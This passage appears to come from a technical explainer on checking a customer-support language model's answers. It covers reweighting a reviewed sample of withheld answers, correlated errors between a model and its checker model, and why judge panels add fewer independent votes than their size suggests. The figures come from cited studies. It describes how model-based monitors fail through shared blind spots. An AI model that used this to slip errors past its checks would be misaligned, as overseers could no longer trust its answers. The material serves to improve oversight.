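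To correct this, the company can have people check a random sample of the withheld answers, without sending them to customers, and give each checked answer more weight in training. If reviewers check one in ten, they will see about 13 of the 126, perhaps nine wrong and four correct. Counting each of them ten times gives 90 and 40, close to the true 89 and 37. Thirteen answers are far too few to train on, so the company would collect them over months. The same method works for passages that the reranker left out. The answers shown to customers need independent checks too, because weighting can't correct a wrong rating.

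### Whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes

A common safeguard is to have another language model check the first one's answer. How much this helps depends on how often both are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

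$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving one model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, a more accurate checker therefore helps more than one from a different model family.

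Their measurements on 15 open models are consistent with this. With one kind of probe on the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the same change raised joint errors from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Models of similar origin share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs drawn from 349 models on the questions both models got wrong. Coming from the same company was associated with about seven percentage points more agreement on the wrong answer, and having the same architecture with about eight. But more accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, regardless of who built them, so agreement on wrong answers may increase as models improve.

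Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes is roughly

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.2$$

On one dataset, a panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two others, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. People also disagree about many of the items, so some of the answers counted as errors are matters of judgement.

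*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used questions with definite answers and got a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote probably did worse than the best model partly because it gave weak models an equal say.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both models read only the monthly-plan passage, they would wrongly accept "no refund is due" and reject "a refund is due". This method would miss that error because the answers don't contradict each other.

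Giving the checker different information would help more with errors of this kind than changing its weights. It could look up the customer's plan in the billing database, or run its own search using the question and the draft answer. Suppose a second search finds the right passage for half of the 200 errors made without that passage, and the detector then catches 80% of those. Its recall on this group rises from 20% to 50%, and the share of shown answers that are wrong falls from 19.7% to 13.8%, provided false alarms don't increase. A second search that uses the same embedding model will tend to miss the same passages, so if the first search used embeddings, keyword search is the better choice for the check.
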